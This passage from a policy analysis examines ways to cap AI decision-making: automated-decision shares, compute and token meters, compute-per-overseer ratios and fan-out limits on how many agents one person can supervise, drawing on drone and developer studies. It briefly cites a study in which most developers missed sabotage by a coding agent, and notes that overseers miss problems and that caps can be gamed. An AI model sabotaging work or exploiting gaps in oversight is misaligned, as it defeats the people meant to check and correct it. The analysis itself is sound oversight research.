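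Another approach is to estimate what the AI's work would have cost if people had done it. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who perform it. By this measure, the average value of a chat task fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November 2025 and February 2026, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions and coding moved elsewhere. Anthropic also compared Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and found that their average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The two averages don't conflict, because they cover different products, but a regulator would get opposite impressions of the trend depending on which one it used.

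AI's own effect on prices may also distort such estimates. If AI drives down what freelancers charge for translation, an AI's translation will count for less the following year, even though people rely on AI more. The researchers who made the freelance comparison warn against reading its results as literal dollar values.

### The denominator problem

Even with perfect records, a share can change a lot while people's work stays the same. Suppose the staff of a company make 100 decisions a month, and go on making the same 100 while the company automates more and more of its other activities:

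| Human decisions | Automated decisions | Automated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99% |

AI may be writing a large share of code without reducing the amount that engineers write by hand. In *Anthropic Technical Expert*, Richmond (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as before. If an engineer used to write 100 lines by hand and now ships 800, of which AI wrote 80%, the engineer still writes 160 lines, more than before. Most engineers probably write much less by hand than they used to, but the 80% figure is compatible with either an increase or a decrease.

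A supporter of share caps can reply that the rising share still matters. If the 9,800 extra decisions concern loans, jobs or benefits, people decide a smaller share of what happens to others, and the gradual-disempowerment argument is about this kind of relative decline. The reply is good when the new decisions replace human judgment or commit real resources. But a plain share gives the same weight to decisions nobody used to make, such as which of a million spam messages to block, and for those the reply is weak.

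If automated decisions are capped at a fraction *s* of all decisions, a firm may make *s*/(1 − *s*) automated decisions for each human one, which is 1.5 at a cap of 60%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A company with 100 human and 900 automated decisions could therefore meet a 60% cap by cutting the automated ones to 150. It could also keep all 900 and raise the human ones to 600, for instance by splitting each staff approval into six sign-offs, which would cost much less than cutting automation but give people no more control.

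Firms could also break a cap by accident. A company with 100 human and 150 automated decisions has an automated share of 60%. If demand for the work its staff handle fell by half, that share would rise to 75%, even though the company had automated nothing new.

### What a share cap would need

The most useful protection against padding would be a fixed list of decision types, with a separate share for each. The list could include loan refusals and leave out internal sign-offs, so adding sign-offs would not change the measured shares. Separate shares would also keep one company's product listings from outweighing everyone else's decisions, as they do in the EU total. The list should favor types that a firm can't easily multiply, such as decisions on applications or claims.

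Everyone would then have to report in the same format and define terms the same way. The EU's database has a common format but lacks common definitions, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of full, partial and no automation. A definition used for a cap should refer to something that leaves evidence. For example, a decision could count as human only if a person opened the case file before the result took effect and had the power to change it.

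Trujillo and colleagues also want software to check every report before publication. This would catch missing fields and wrong language codes, but not a false "not automated" label. Detecting false labels requires auditors who can compare the filed records with the company's internal logs. Maynard describes the EU data as self-reported and unaudited, which suggests that this is not happening now. Auditors would need only about 1,000 randomly chosen records to estimate a share to within roughly three percentage points, whether the company files a million or a billion. Their difficulty would be finding out whether a person really made each of those 1,000 decisions. A company that passed every audit could still freely automate any type of decision that the list left out.

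## Computing power and tokens as measures of AI decision-making

A regulator who can't find a workable unit for counting decisions could instead measure the computing power or tokens used to make them. Every answer from an AI model uses inference compute and tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that make up the model's input and output. Companies already meter both, because AI providers bill by the token and data centers rent out chips by the hour. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four record the tokens for each request, including those a model uses for internal reasoning. A tax on tokens would rely on the same records.

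Large data centers are also few and hard to hide. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the Chinese province of Guizhou had 50 key data centers in late July 2026, with a combined capacity of 177 exaflops (an exaflops is a quintillion operations per second). That is about 8% of China's AI computing capacity, which the industry ministry put at 2,185 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상* (2026). Inspectors could visit 50 data centers in a few months, but they could not watch every decision the machines there make.

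### Four meters

A cap on compute could use any of four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Who could read it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | Arithmetic steps that chips perform | Engineers, who estimate them from the model's size and token count | The model's size is often secret |
| Chip-hours | Hours that chips spend working | The data center's operator | An hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one |
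| Tokens | Text and other data going in and out | The company that serves the model | A token takes more computing in a large model than in a small one |
| Spending | Money paid for AI use | The customer's accountants | Prices fall quickly, and a firm that runs its own model gets no bill |

The most detailed proposal uses chip-hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want every AI company to log all its computing by chip type, model and purpose, and an independent auditor to check the log. They estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They aim to slow the development of AI, so they would limit the share of compute used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. Moving chips from research to serving customers could easily increase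 delegation, so a regulator who wanted less delegation would also need to limit inference.

Spending is the easiest measure to find in published figures, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers training as well as inference, and it doesn't show what customers used the models for.

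### From compute to decisions

To convert compute into a number of decisions, a regulator would have to know three other quantities:

decisions = compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per task × tasks per decision)

Multiplying the result by the average consequence of a decision would then give something close to the total influence of the machines.

Compute per token depends mainly on the model's size. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses (a number adjusted in training). A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, and one that uses 10 billion needs about 20 billion. Caching also reduces compute per token. After a model has read a long contract, for example, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them for the next question, so the same text takes much less computing the second time.

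Tokens per task vary even more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chat about code. Most were input tokens, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 1.05 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. A regulator that counted every token read would get a figure more than ten times as large as one that counted only new tokens.

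Token use could differ up to 30-fold between two runs of the same task, although the highest-usage run typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results, and agents in the high-usage runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Token use was also only loosely related to difficulty. Among the problems that experts thought a programmer could solve within 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

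A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by testing. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a single trial run costing 11 cents predicts what a coding task will cost under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. A 36% error might be good enough for one narrow job, but a regulator would have to repeat the test for every kind of work under the cap.

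The number of tasks per decision depends on how a firm organizes its work. One insurer might have an agent read each claim, a second agent look for fraud and a third review their conclusions, while another has one agent do everything. A cap on tokens would penalize the first insurer for checking its results. It would also penalize a firm for letting a model reason longer or try a problem several times, even when this improved its decisions.

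Computing power and token counts do not measure the consequences of a decision. A model may use as many tokens to refuse a $500 loan as to refuse a $5 million one.

Moderate differences in each factor multiply into a large difference in the number of decisions. Suppose two companies can each use 10^21 operations. The first uses 200 billion operations per token, 50,000 tokens per task and two tasks per decision, so it can make 50,000 decisions. The second uses a model a tenth the size, half as many tokens per task and one task per decision, so it can make 2 million.

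### What token volumes reveal

Customers who connect their software to Google's own models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The later figure comes to about 46 trillion a day. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that Google's models made between four and five times as many decisions, because a small change in the type of work could have the same effect. If a provider handles 1,000 equally long chats and three of them are replaced by coding tasks for agents, each using 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat, its token volume rises 4.6-fold while the number of jobs stays at 1,000.

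National totals are less clear. *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's daily use passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, after growing more than 1,000-fold in just over two years. *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026) gives a figure of over 500 trillion for June. Either use more than tripled in three months or the two totals cover different things. A cap would need a fixed rule that settles, for example, whether a company's use of its own models counts.

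### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed dollar limit on AI spending permits more work each year as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. If the cost of ordinary work falls at the same rate, a fixed cap buys 13 times as much work after one year and 169 times as much after two. An insurer that could automate 10,000 claims a year at the start could automate 1.69 million a year two years later under the same cap. To keep the amount of work steady, the regulator would have to cut the limit by about 47% every quarter.

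How fast costs fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Even at the lowest of these rates, 3.23-fold a year, a constant cap would allow ten times as much work after two years.

Firms might use the savings to produce better answers instead of more answers, in which case the number of decisions would grow more slowly. But the cap would not influence that choice.

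A cap on computing operations would still loosen over time, but more slowly than a cap on dollars. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the decline. Much of the rest presumably comes from models that do the same work with fewer operations. A cap on tokens also loosens if newer models need fewer of them. Models already differ widely in how many tokens they use. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 used on average over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

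### Thresholds for training as a precedent

Governments have already set thresholds in computing operations for training AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training that took more than 10^26. Exceeding either threshold triggers duties but is not prohibited. Ansari notes that neither rule addresses inference.

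Even in training, the number of operations has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The American reporting rule would not have covered them if it had still been in force. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous systems.

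Kaplan also considers basing limits on pretraining loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute alone. That may well be true, but a model's loss stays the same however many claims it settles.

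Developers can also use inference to get around training thresholds, by training a smaller model and letting it reason longer or try each problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then take only 10^24. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicts serious problems if regulators try to close this gap by counting inference toward the threshold. The threshold is supposed to separate systems that could be dangerous from those that can't be, but a running total of use would eventually push any popular model over it, however harmless the model was. If each token took 200 billion operations, customers of Google's models would use about 10^25 operations, the EU's training threshold, in a single day.

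*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) favors a broader compute rule. One version would count all the computing used to develop and run a model, and providers would report large amounts to regulators unless the customer was trusted or authorized. Reporting is more promising than an automatic limit, because a regulator who receives a report can find out what the customer is doing before deciding whether to step in.

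### Compute per overseer

A limit on total compute leaves open how many people watch the machines. The third family of caps brings them in with a ratio:

compute per overseer-hour = inference compute in a period ÷ hours that overseers spend on duty in that period

As with China's remote taxi officers, hours on duty are a better divisor than headcount because staff work in shifts.

Deciding who counts as an overseer is harder. A chatbot's user arguably supervises every reply, which would give a popular chat service hundreds of millions of overseers and a tiny ratio of computing to overseers. An agent that works overnight may have no overseer. A sensible rule would count only people whose job is to watch a particular system, who are on duty while it runs and who can stop it. It would also count each of their hours once, even if they watch systems for several firms. Someone would then have to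 combine the customer's staff records with records of its computing use from the company that runs the chips, because that company doesn't know who supervises the systems and the customer usually doesn't know the size of the model.

Suppose the limit is 10^18 operations per overseer-hour and an insurer's model settles 10,000 claims a day. Each claim takes 50,000 tokens at 200 billion operations per token, so the daily total is 10^20 operations. Ten overseers working eight hours each provide 80 overseer-hours, so the insurer exceeds the limit by 25%. It could comply by adding 20 overseer-hours a day, which would raise the overseer time available per claim from 29 seconds to 36. It could also comply by switching to a model a fifth smaller, which would leave the time per claim at 29 seconds.

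Now compare that insurer, after it has hired the extra staff, with a competitor that uses a small model and lets it reason very little:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens per claim | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations per day | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Overseer-hours per day | 100 | 100 |
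| Operations per overseer-hour | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Overseer time per claim | 36 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

Both firms meet the limit exactly, but the second delegates 100 times as many decisions to its model. Its overseers could spend 36 seconds on only one claim in 100. Its model probably also makes more mistakes, so it needs more supervision than the first firm's model but gets less. The regulator could correct for this by setting a separate limit for each model and type of claim. But it would need to know how many claims a given amount of computing settles, and with that information it could simply limit claims per overseer.

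### Small models, personal devices and foreign data centers

A cap that relies on metering at large data centers misses AI that runs elsewhere, including models on their owners' computers, where no provider meters them. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed frontier models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

How much this matters depends on what the cap is for. A personal computer that processes 50 tokens a second can process about 4.3 million a day, so more than 10 million such computers would have to run nonstop to match the traffic to Google's models. Leakage on that scale would be slow and conspicuous. But at 5,000 tokens per application, one computer could decide 10,000 loan applications, a year's worth for the bank in the earlier example, in 12 days. *How should we define “capabilities activities”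 for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that use little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing AI research, which uses enormous amounts of computing, but it would be a mistake in a rule about loans.

Foreign data centers are a bigger threat to a limit on the total. A company can send its requests abroad, and Ansari notes that providers' logs show the region that handled a request but don't prove where the chips are. Providers already limit how many tokens each customer may use per minute, but a customer can spread its work over several accounts or countries. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms in the study, from token records to off-switches, as adequate against a capable state that wants to evade them. Counting chips at the border can also miss some. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers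 moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

### The case for a rough ceiling

A limit on a country's total computing for inference could still be useful to someone worried about gradual disempowerment, because it would restrain automation as a whole without requiring a definition of a decision. It would also be harder to game than a share cap or a limit on agents, since splitting staff approvals or merging agents does not reduce the work that machines do. Random differences between tasks, such as the 30-fold spread between runs, would largely average out across a country, but a general move to smaller models would not.

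The ceiling would restrict a hospital that screens molecules for new drugs as much as an insurer that denies claims. It would also need regular updates. Every quarter, a regulator could run a fixed set of ordinary office tasks on the most efficient model that does them well, and lower the ceiling as the computing they require falls. If that computing fell nearly as fast as prices have, every company's allowance would shrink by almost half each quarter, and firms that had just bought chips would oppose the cuts.

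A government unwilling to do that could keep the ceiling fixed. Automated work would still grow as efficiency improved, but not because companies added chips. In China, where AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, a fixed ceiling would have prevented much of the growth in automated work.

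## How many AI agents one person can supervise

An overseer ratio avoids having to convert computing power into decisions, but it still requires counting agents and overseers. Both counts depend on how "agent" and "overseer" are defined, and the number of machines one person can handle varies several-fold between jobs.

### What counts as one agent

Definitions of an agent usually start from a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a language model run by software that lets it work in several steps, rather than answer a single prompt, and change its approach in response to the results. An inspector could use this definition to decide whether something is an agent, but not to count how many agents there are.

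Suppose a manager tells a coding agent to update a company's website. The agent starts five sub-agents, and one of these makes two copies of itself to try out alternatives. Eight agent loops are now running, all on the same model. The company could report one agent, because the manager opened one session, or eight, because eight loops are running. Ten minutes later the sub-agents and copies have finished, and both counts are one. If this happens 50 times a day, one after another, the company starts 350 sub-agents and copies but never runs more than eight agents at once.

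A rule about supervision should probably count the agents that run at the same time, because the overseer has to divide their attention among them. It should also count sub-agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that work on long tasks, reports that developers have mostly scaled up their systems by splitting tasks among several agents, each with its own loop, and a count of sessions would miss that growth.

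Broad definitions also cause problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* counts copies, agents created by other agents, and any system made up of several agents acting together. The website team's eight agents could then count as nine, because the team itself is also an agent. The definition covers only systems that act without a person approving each action, so a company could take an agent out of the count by paying someone to click "approve" before every step, even if that person never read what the agent was about to do.

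### Identifiers and registries

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if every agent had a registration number, as aircraft do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to find information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Governments could also use statistics based on identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings. With such records, a bank that dealt with 400 agents in a day could tell a regulator how many belonged to each company.

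To avoid double counting, agents' identifiers would have to work across organizations. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell instances apart within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If a bank, a shop and an airline each gave the same agent a local identifier, a regulator who added up their reports would count it three times.

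*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry in which every copy of an agent has its own entry, listed under the agent that made it. The owner would have to state in advance whether an agent may copy itself, how often, on which machines and for how many generations. Participating services would refuse unregistered agents. The registry could also record limits for a whole collection of agents, which is close to a cap on their number.

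Identifiers would help less with agents that try to avoid detection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that people could steal or compromise identifiers, and that services may find it harder to require them if they also deal with systems other than agents. An online shop can't easily turn away every visitor without an identifier, since most of its customers are people. An agent that only edits files inside its own company might never use a service that requires one. Even a perfect registry would not stop a company from merging its agents to lower the count.

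### Who counts as an overseer

Counting only the overseers on duty, rather than everyone employed, allows for shifts, but it still includes people who aren't watching the agents. Suppose a company has 100 agents and ten overseers on duty, and each overseer spends half of every hour answering customers' emails. The company has ten agents per overseer on duty, but on average only five overseers are free to watch the agents, which is 20 agents each.

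*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of one person with several agents. In each period the person is available only with a certain probability, because they check on the agents between other duties. A rule could raise that probability by banning other tasks, as Long Beach does for employees who watch self-checkouts. But staff records wouldn't show whether a person at the right screen had noticed that an agent was stuck, and in experiments with drones, noticing this mattered most.

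### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied the ratio for more than 20 years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a robot that nobody is attending to. Its performance declines over time, for example because it runs into an obstacle. Neglect time is how long the robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of that time passes in the person's head, where nobody can measure it.)

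The robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts as long as both times together, and it needs the person only for the second part. The share of the person's attention that it takes up is interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time). Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working acceptably, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 2 minutes of help, the overseer can help ten others before the first needs attention again, so one person can supervise 11 agents (the fan-out). An agent that needs constant attention has a neglect time of zero and a fan-out of one.

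The formula depends on a judgment about what work is acceptable. If one company thinks its agents' work becomes unacceptable after 20 minutes alone and another tolerates an hour, the second would calculate a fan-out of 31 for identical agents. Both could defend their figures to a regulator, because the formula doesn't define "acceptable".

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how the number of robots one person can supervise changes with the type of robot and the task. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was expected to use, and the researchers recorded how many were moving on average. The simplest robot stopped at every obstacle, a better one bounced off and kept trying, and the best planned a route around the obstacles it could see.

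| Maze and screen | Robot that stops | Robot that bounces | Robot that plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, smaller screen | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, although everyone searched a maze with the same simple controls. A cap of five robots per person would have been about right for the planning robots in the denser maze, far too high for the simplest robots, and lower than necessary for the planning robots in the easier maze.

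Fan-out also rose from 0.89 to 2.54 when Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simplest robots to a third, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A regulator could similarly slow AI agents, for instance by requiring a delay before any payment, to give the overseer more time without changing the number of agents.

These figures are probably optimistic. In the first trials, some of the paid students made little effort and kept fewer robots moving than they could have, so the researchers introduced races with prizes, an incentive that an overseer on a night shift doesn't have. The simulated robots also never crashed. If they had, people would have been more cautious about leaving them alone.

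### Waiting time and the drone experiments

The formula describes an ideal overseer. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list its assumptions: machines ask for help one at a time and get it immediately, and the overseer always attends to the right machine and is never idle while one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time that machines spend waiting:

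fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes both the time an agent spends in a queue and the time before the overseer notices a problem. If each agent in the earlier example waits 3 minutes on average before anyone helps it, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5. The correction is more a penalty than a measure of workload, since a machine waiting in a queue takes up none of the overseer's time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

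The experiment had 12 participants, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plan 7 times in an easy half-hour and 13 times in a hard one. The participants were split into four groups of three. The first group saw the schedule as a table, the second saw it as a timeline, and the third saw a timeline with recommendations. For the fourth group, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

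Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easy session and 72% in the hard one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest in the group with the veto, but even there the simple formula had overestimated fan-out considerably. The group that received recommendations did badly because its members became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. With only three people in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but operators often failed to notice that a drone needed them even though they were watching only four.

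In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings used a larger sample (74 people) and a mixed fleet. They modeled delays in switching attention as a function of how busy the operator was. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. An overseer with 11 agents that each need 2 of every 22 minutes is busy all the time. To stay below 70%, that person could supervise at most seven.

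*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine studies, eight on unmanned vehicles and one on air traffic control. One person could manage one or two drones when doing much of the navigation or mission planning, and four or five when software suggested actions for approval. The number reached 8 to 12 only when the machines navigated largely by themselves or acted unless the operator objected. The highest figure, 12, was for Tomahawk missiles, which fly one way and need little from the operator except a choice of target.

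Most of these studies relied on experts to judge whether the operators' performance was acceptable, so the numbers are hard to compare. One model that accounted for missed targets and delays predicted that performance would be best with two to four drones and deteriorate beyond about five. A legal maximum based on the most people can manage would therefore be higher than the number at which they do the job well.

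An operator who can only veto the computer's actions can supervise more agents, partly because the operator has less to do. During the Iraq War, operators of an American Patriot missile system were nominally in charge but had about 15 seconds to stop the computer from firing. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues blame confusing and often incorrect displays, poor training and people's tendency to trust the computer.

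### When many machines ask at once

Average workload is a poor guide to what happens when many machines need help at the same time. Suppose a company has 3,000 machines and 70 overseers, or about 43 machines per person, and each machine needs one minute of help per hour. The overseers then have 3,000 minutes of work each hour and 4,200 minutes to do it in, so they are busy 71% of the time. This is close to the limit from the drone studies but seems manageable.

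If requests arrive independently and any overseer can take any of them, fewer than one in 100 has to wait. Suppose requests then triple for an hour, as when a blackout in San Francisco left many robotaxis requesting help at once. The company receives 9,000 requests in that hour and can answer 4,200, so 4,800 go unanswered. Even if the rate then returned to normal, the overseers would need another four hours to clear the backlog. If all 3,000 machines requested help at the same moment, the last would wait more than 40 minutes.

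The company could prepare for such events by hiring more people, but the ratio it needs depends on the event:

| What the company prepares for | Overseers needed | Machines per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent requests, overseers 71% busy | 70 | 43 |
| Three times as many requests, no backlog | 150 | 20 |
| Three times as many requests, overseers 71% busy | 210 | 14 |
| All machines ask at once, each gets its minute of help within two minutes | 1,500 | 2 |

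AI agents may be especially prone to failing together. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so a faulty update or a misleading web page could affect all of them at once. Agents split between two companies that use different models would share fewer failures than the same number of agents at one company using one model, but a fixed ratio of agents to supervisors would require the same number of supervisors in both cases.

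A ratio also sets the same limit for large and small companies, which is a mistake even when requests are independent. A firm with one overseer and 43 machines has the same ratio as the company above, and its overseer is just as busy, but about seven in ten requests would arrive while that person was helping another machine. The large company does better because its 70 overseers are almost never all busy at once. It loses much of that advantage if each overseer is assigned a fixed set of machines, or if overseers need a long time to understand a machine they haven't seen before.

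### What management research can add

*Intelligent AI Delegation* summarizes research on span of control, the number of people one manager supervises. It reports that the best number depends on the organization's goals and field, and on how much the organization values low cost compared with performance and reliability. It adds that getting the structure right matters most when the work is complex. The paper connects these findings to contingency theory, which holds that no structure is best for every organization, and the research offers regulators no universal number.

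Theoretical work on AI supports the same conclusion. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a designer who chooses the size of a team of agents and their rewards, and finds that the best size depends on the environment but the best rewards don't. Ray also finds it efficient to assign the best supervisors to the best agents. If that holds for human overseers, a uniform ratio might be too strict for experts with reliable agents and too loose for beginners with poor ones.

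The comparison with managers has limits. Ten employees can notice when a task is beyond their ability and tell their manager, and they rarely all make the same mistake at once. They also work slowly enough for a manager to follow at least some of what they do.

As in management, the number of agents under one person depends on the layers of hierarchy. If one person supervises ten agents and each of those directs ten more, 110 agents are working under that person, and one more layer would make it 1,110. Most of us accept that a chief executive is in charge of thousands of people in this way, but a company's middle managers can refuse an order and be held responsible in court. When the middle managers are AI agents, the person at the top has to rely on software to report what other software is doing. A cap that counted only direct reports would leave the total unlimited, so a rule meant to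 keep people in control should count every agent below the overseer.

### People who supervise software agents

There is much less evidence on AI agents than on drones, and most of it comes from programmers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most each had tried was generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 found coordination and monitoring a burden. Some returned to a session to find that the agent had stopped to ask a question and was still waiting for an answer.

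The same team built a tool that plans tasks, keeps records and shows which agent needs attention, and tested it on 16 developers. Each of them worked for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, on two small programming projects with six tasks each:

| Average per person | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
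| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The participants also needed less effort to keep track of the agents. But although better tools helped them run more agents, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. This is a reason to doubt that the number of agents a person runs is a good measure of control.

The number of tasks may have held these figures down. In each project, two tasks changed the same file and another depended on an earlier one, so at most four agents could sensibly work at once. Olsen and Goodrich call it "task saturation" when a job has no use for more machines even though the person could manage them. Most participants were also fairly new to working with several agents. On the other hand, they didn't have to review the agents' code, which is the most demanding part of the job. The experiment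 therefore measured how many agents people can keep busy, not how many mistakes they would catch. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of developers missed sabotage by a coding agent.

Reviewing agents' work could greatly reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Someone reading everything could not keep up with even one agent that wrote continuously. In the earlier example, the overseer spent 2 minutes helping each agent after 20 minutes of work. If checking the work took another 10 minutes, the interaction time would be 12 minutes and the fan-out would fall from 11 to less than 3.

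For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards. Only the watching resembles what drone operators do, so a log of the time spent on a running agent would leave out much of the oversight. Reviewing code was difficult, and some developers took a shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This makes the interaction time much shorter, but nobody checks for errors that the tests don't cover.

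The order in which people answer agents' questions also matters. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person, or get on with other parts of its task. An agent with plenty of other work should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while it keeps working. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions that are waiting, so no ranking that looks at each agent separately is optimal. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a scheduling method that compares tasks in pairs reduced the combined losses from delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules, with the same number of agents per person under every method. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it doesn't account for errors of judgment.

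Davenport's guess that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents fits this evidence reasonably well, but only because it is so vague. Three or four agents per person seems typical for programming today, and the right number could be well above ten for small, routine jobs.

### Why a fixed ratio ages

The formula with waiting time shows how far a change in circumstances can move the right ratio. The figures below are invented and start from the same example:

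| Change | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | None | 11 |
| More autonomous agents | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | None | 21 |
| Better tools for the overseer | 20 minutes | 1 minute | None | 21 |
| Harder tasks | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 3 |
| Failures that arrive together | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 |

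Suppose a legislature sets the cap at 11 agents per person. If the agents become more autonomous, overseers at the cap will be busy only about half the time, and companies will complain that the law makes them pay people to wait. The complaint would have some merit, but spare time also lets overseers cope when many agents fail at once.

The cap could also become too loose, and nobody would have a financial reason to point it out. Suppose new agents do ten times as much work in the same 20 minutes, and checking it takes 20 minutes instead of 2. The fan-out would fall from 11 to 2, but the law would still allow 11. A company could comply while its overseers checked less than a fifth of what the agents produced.

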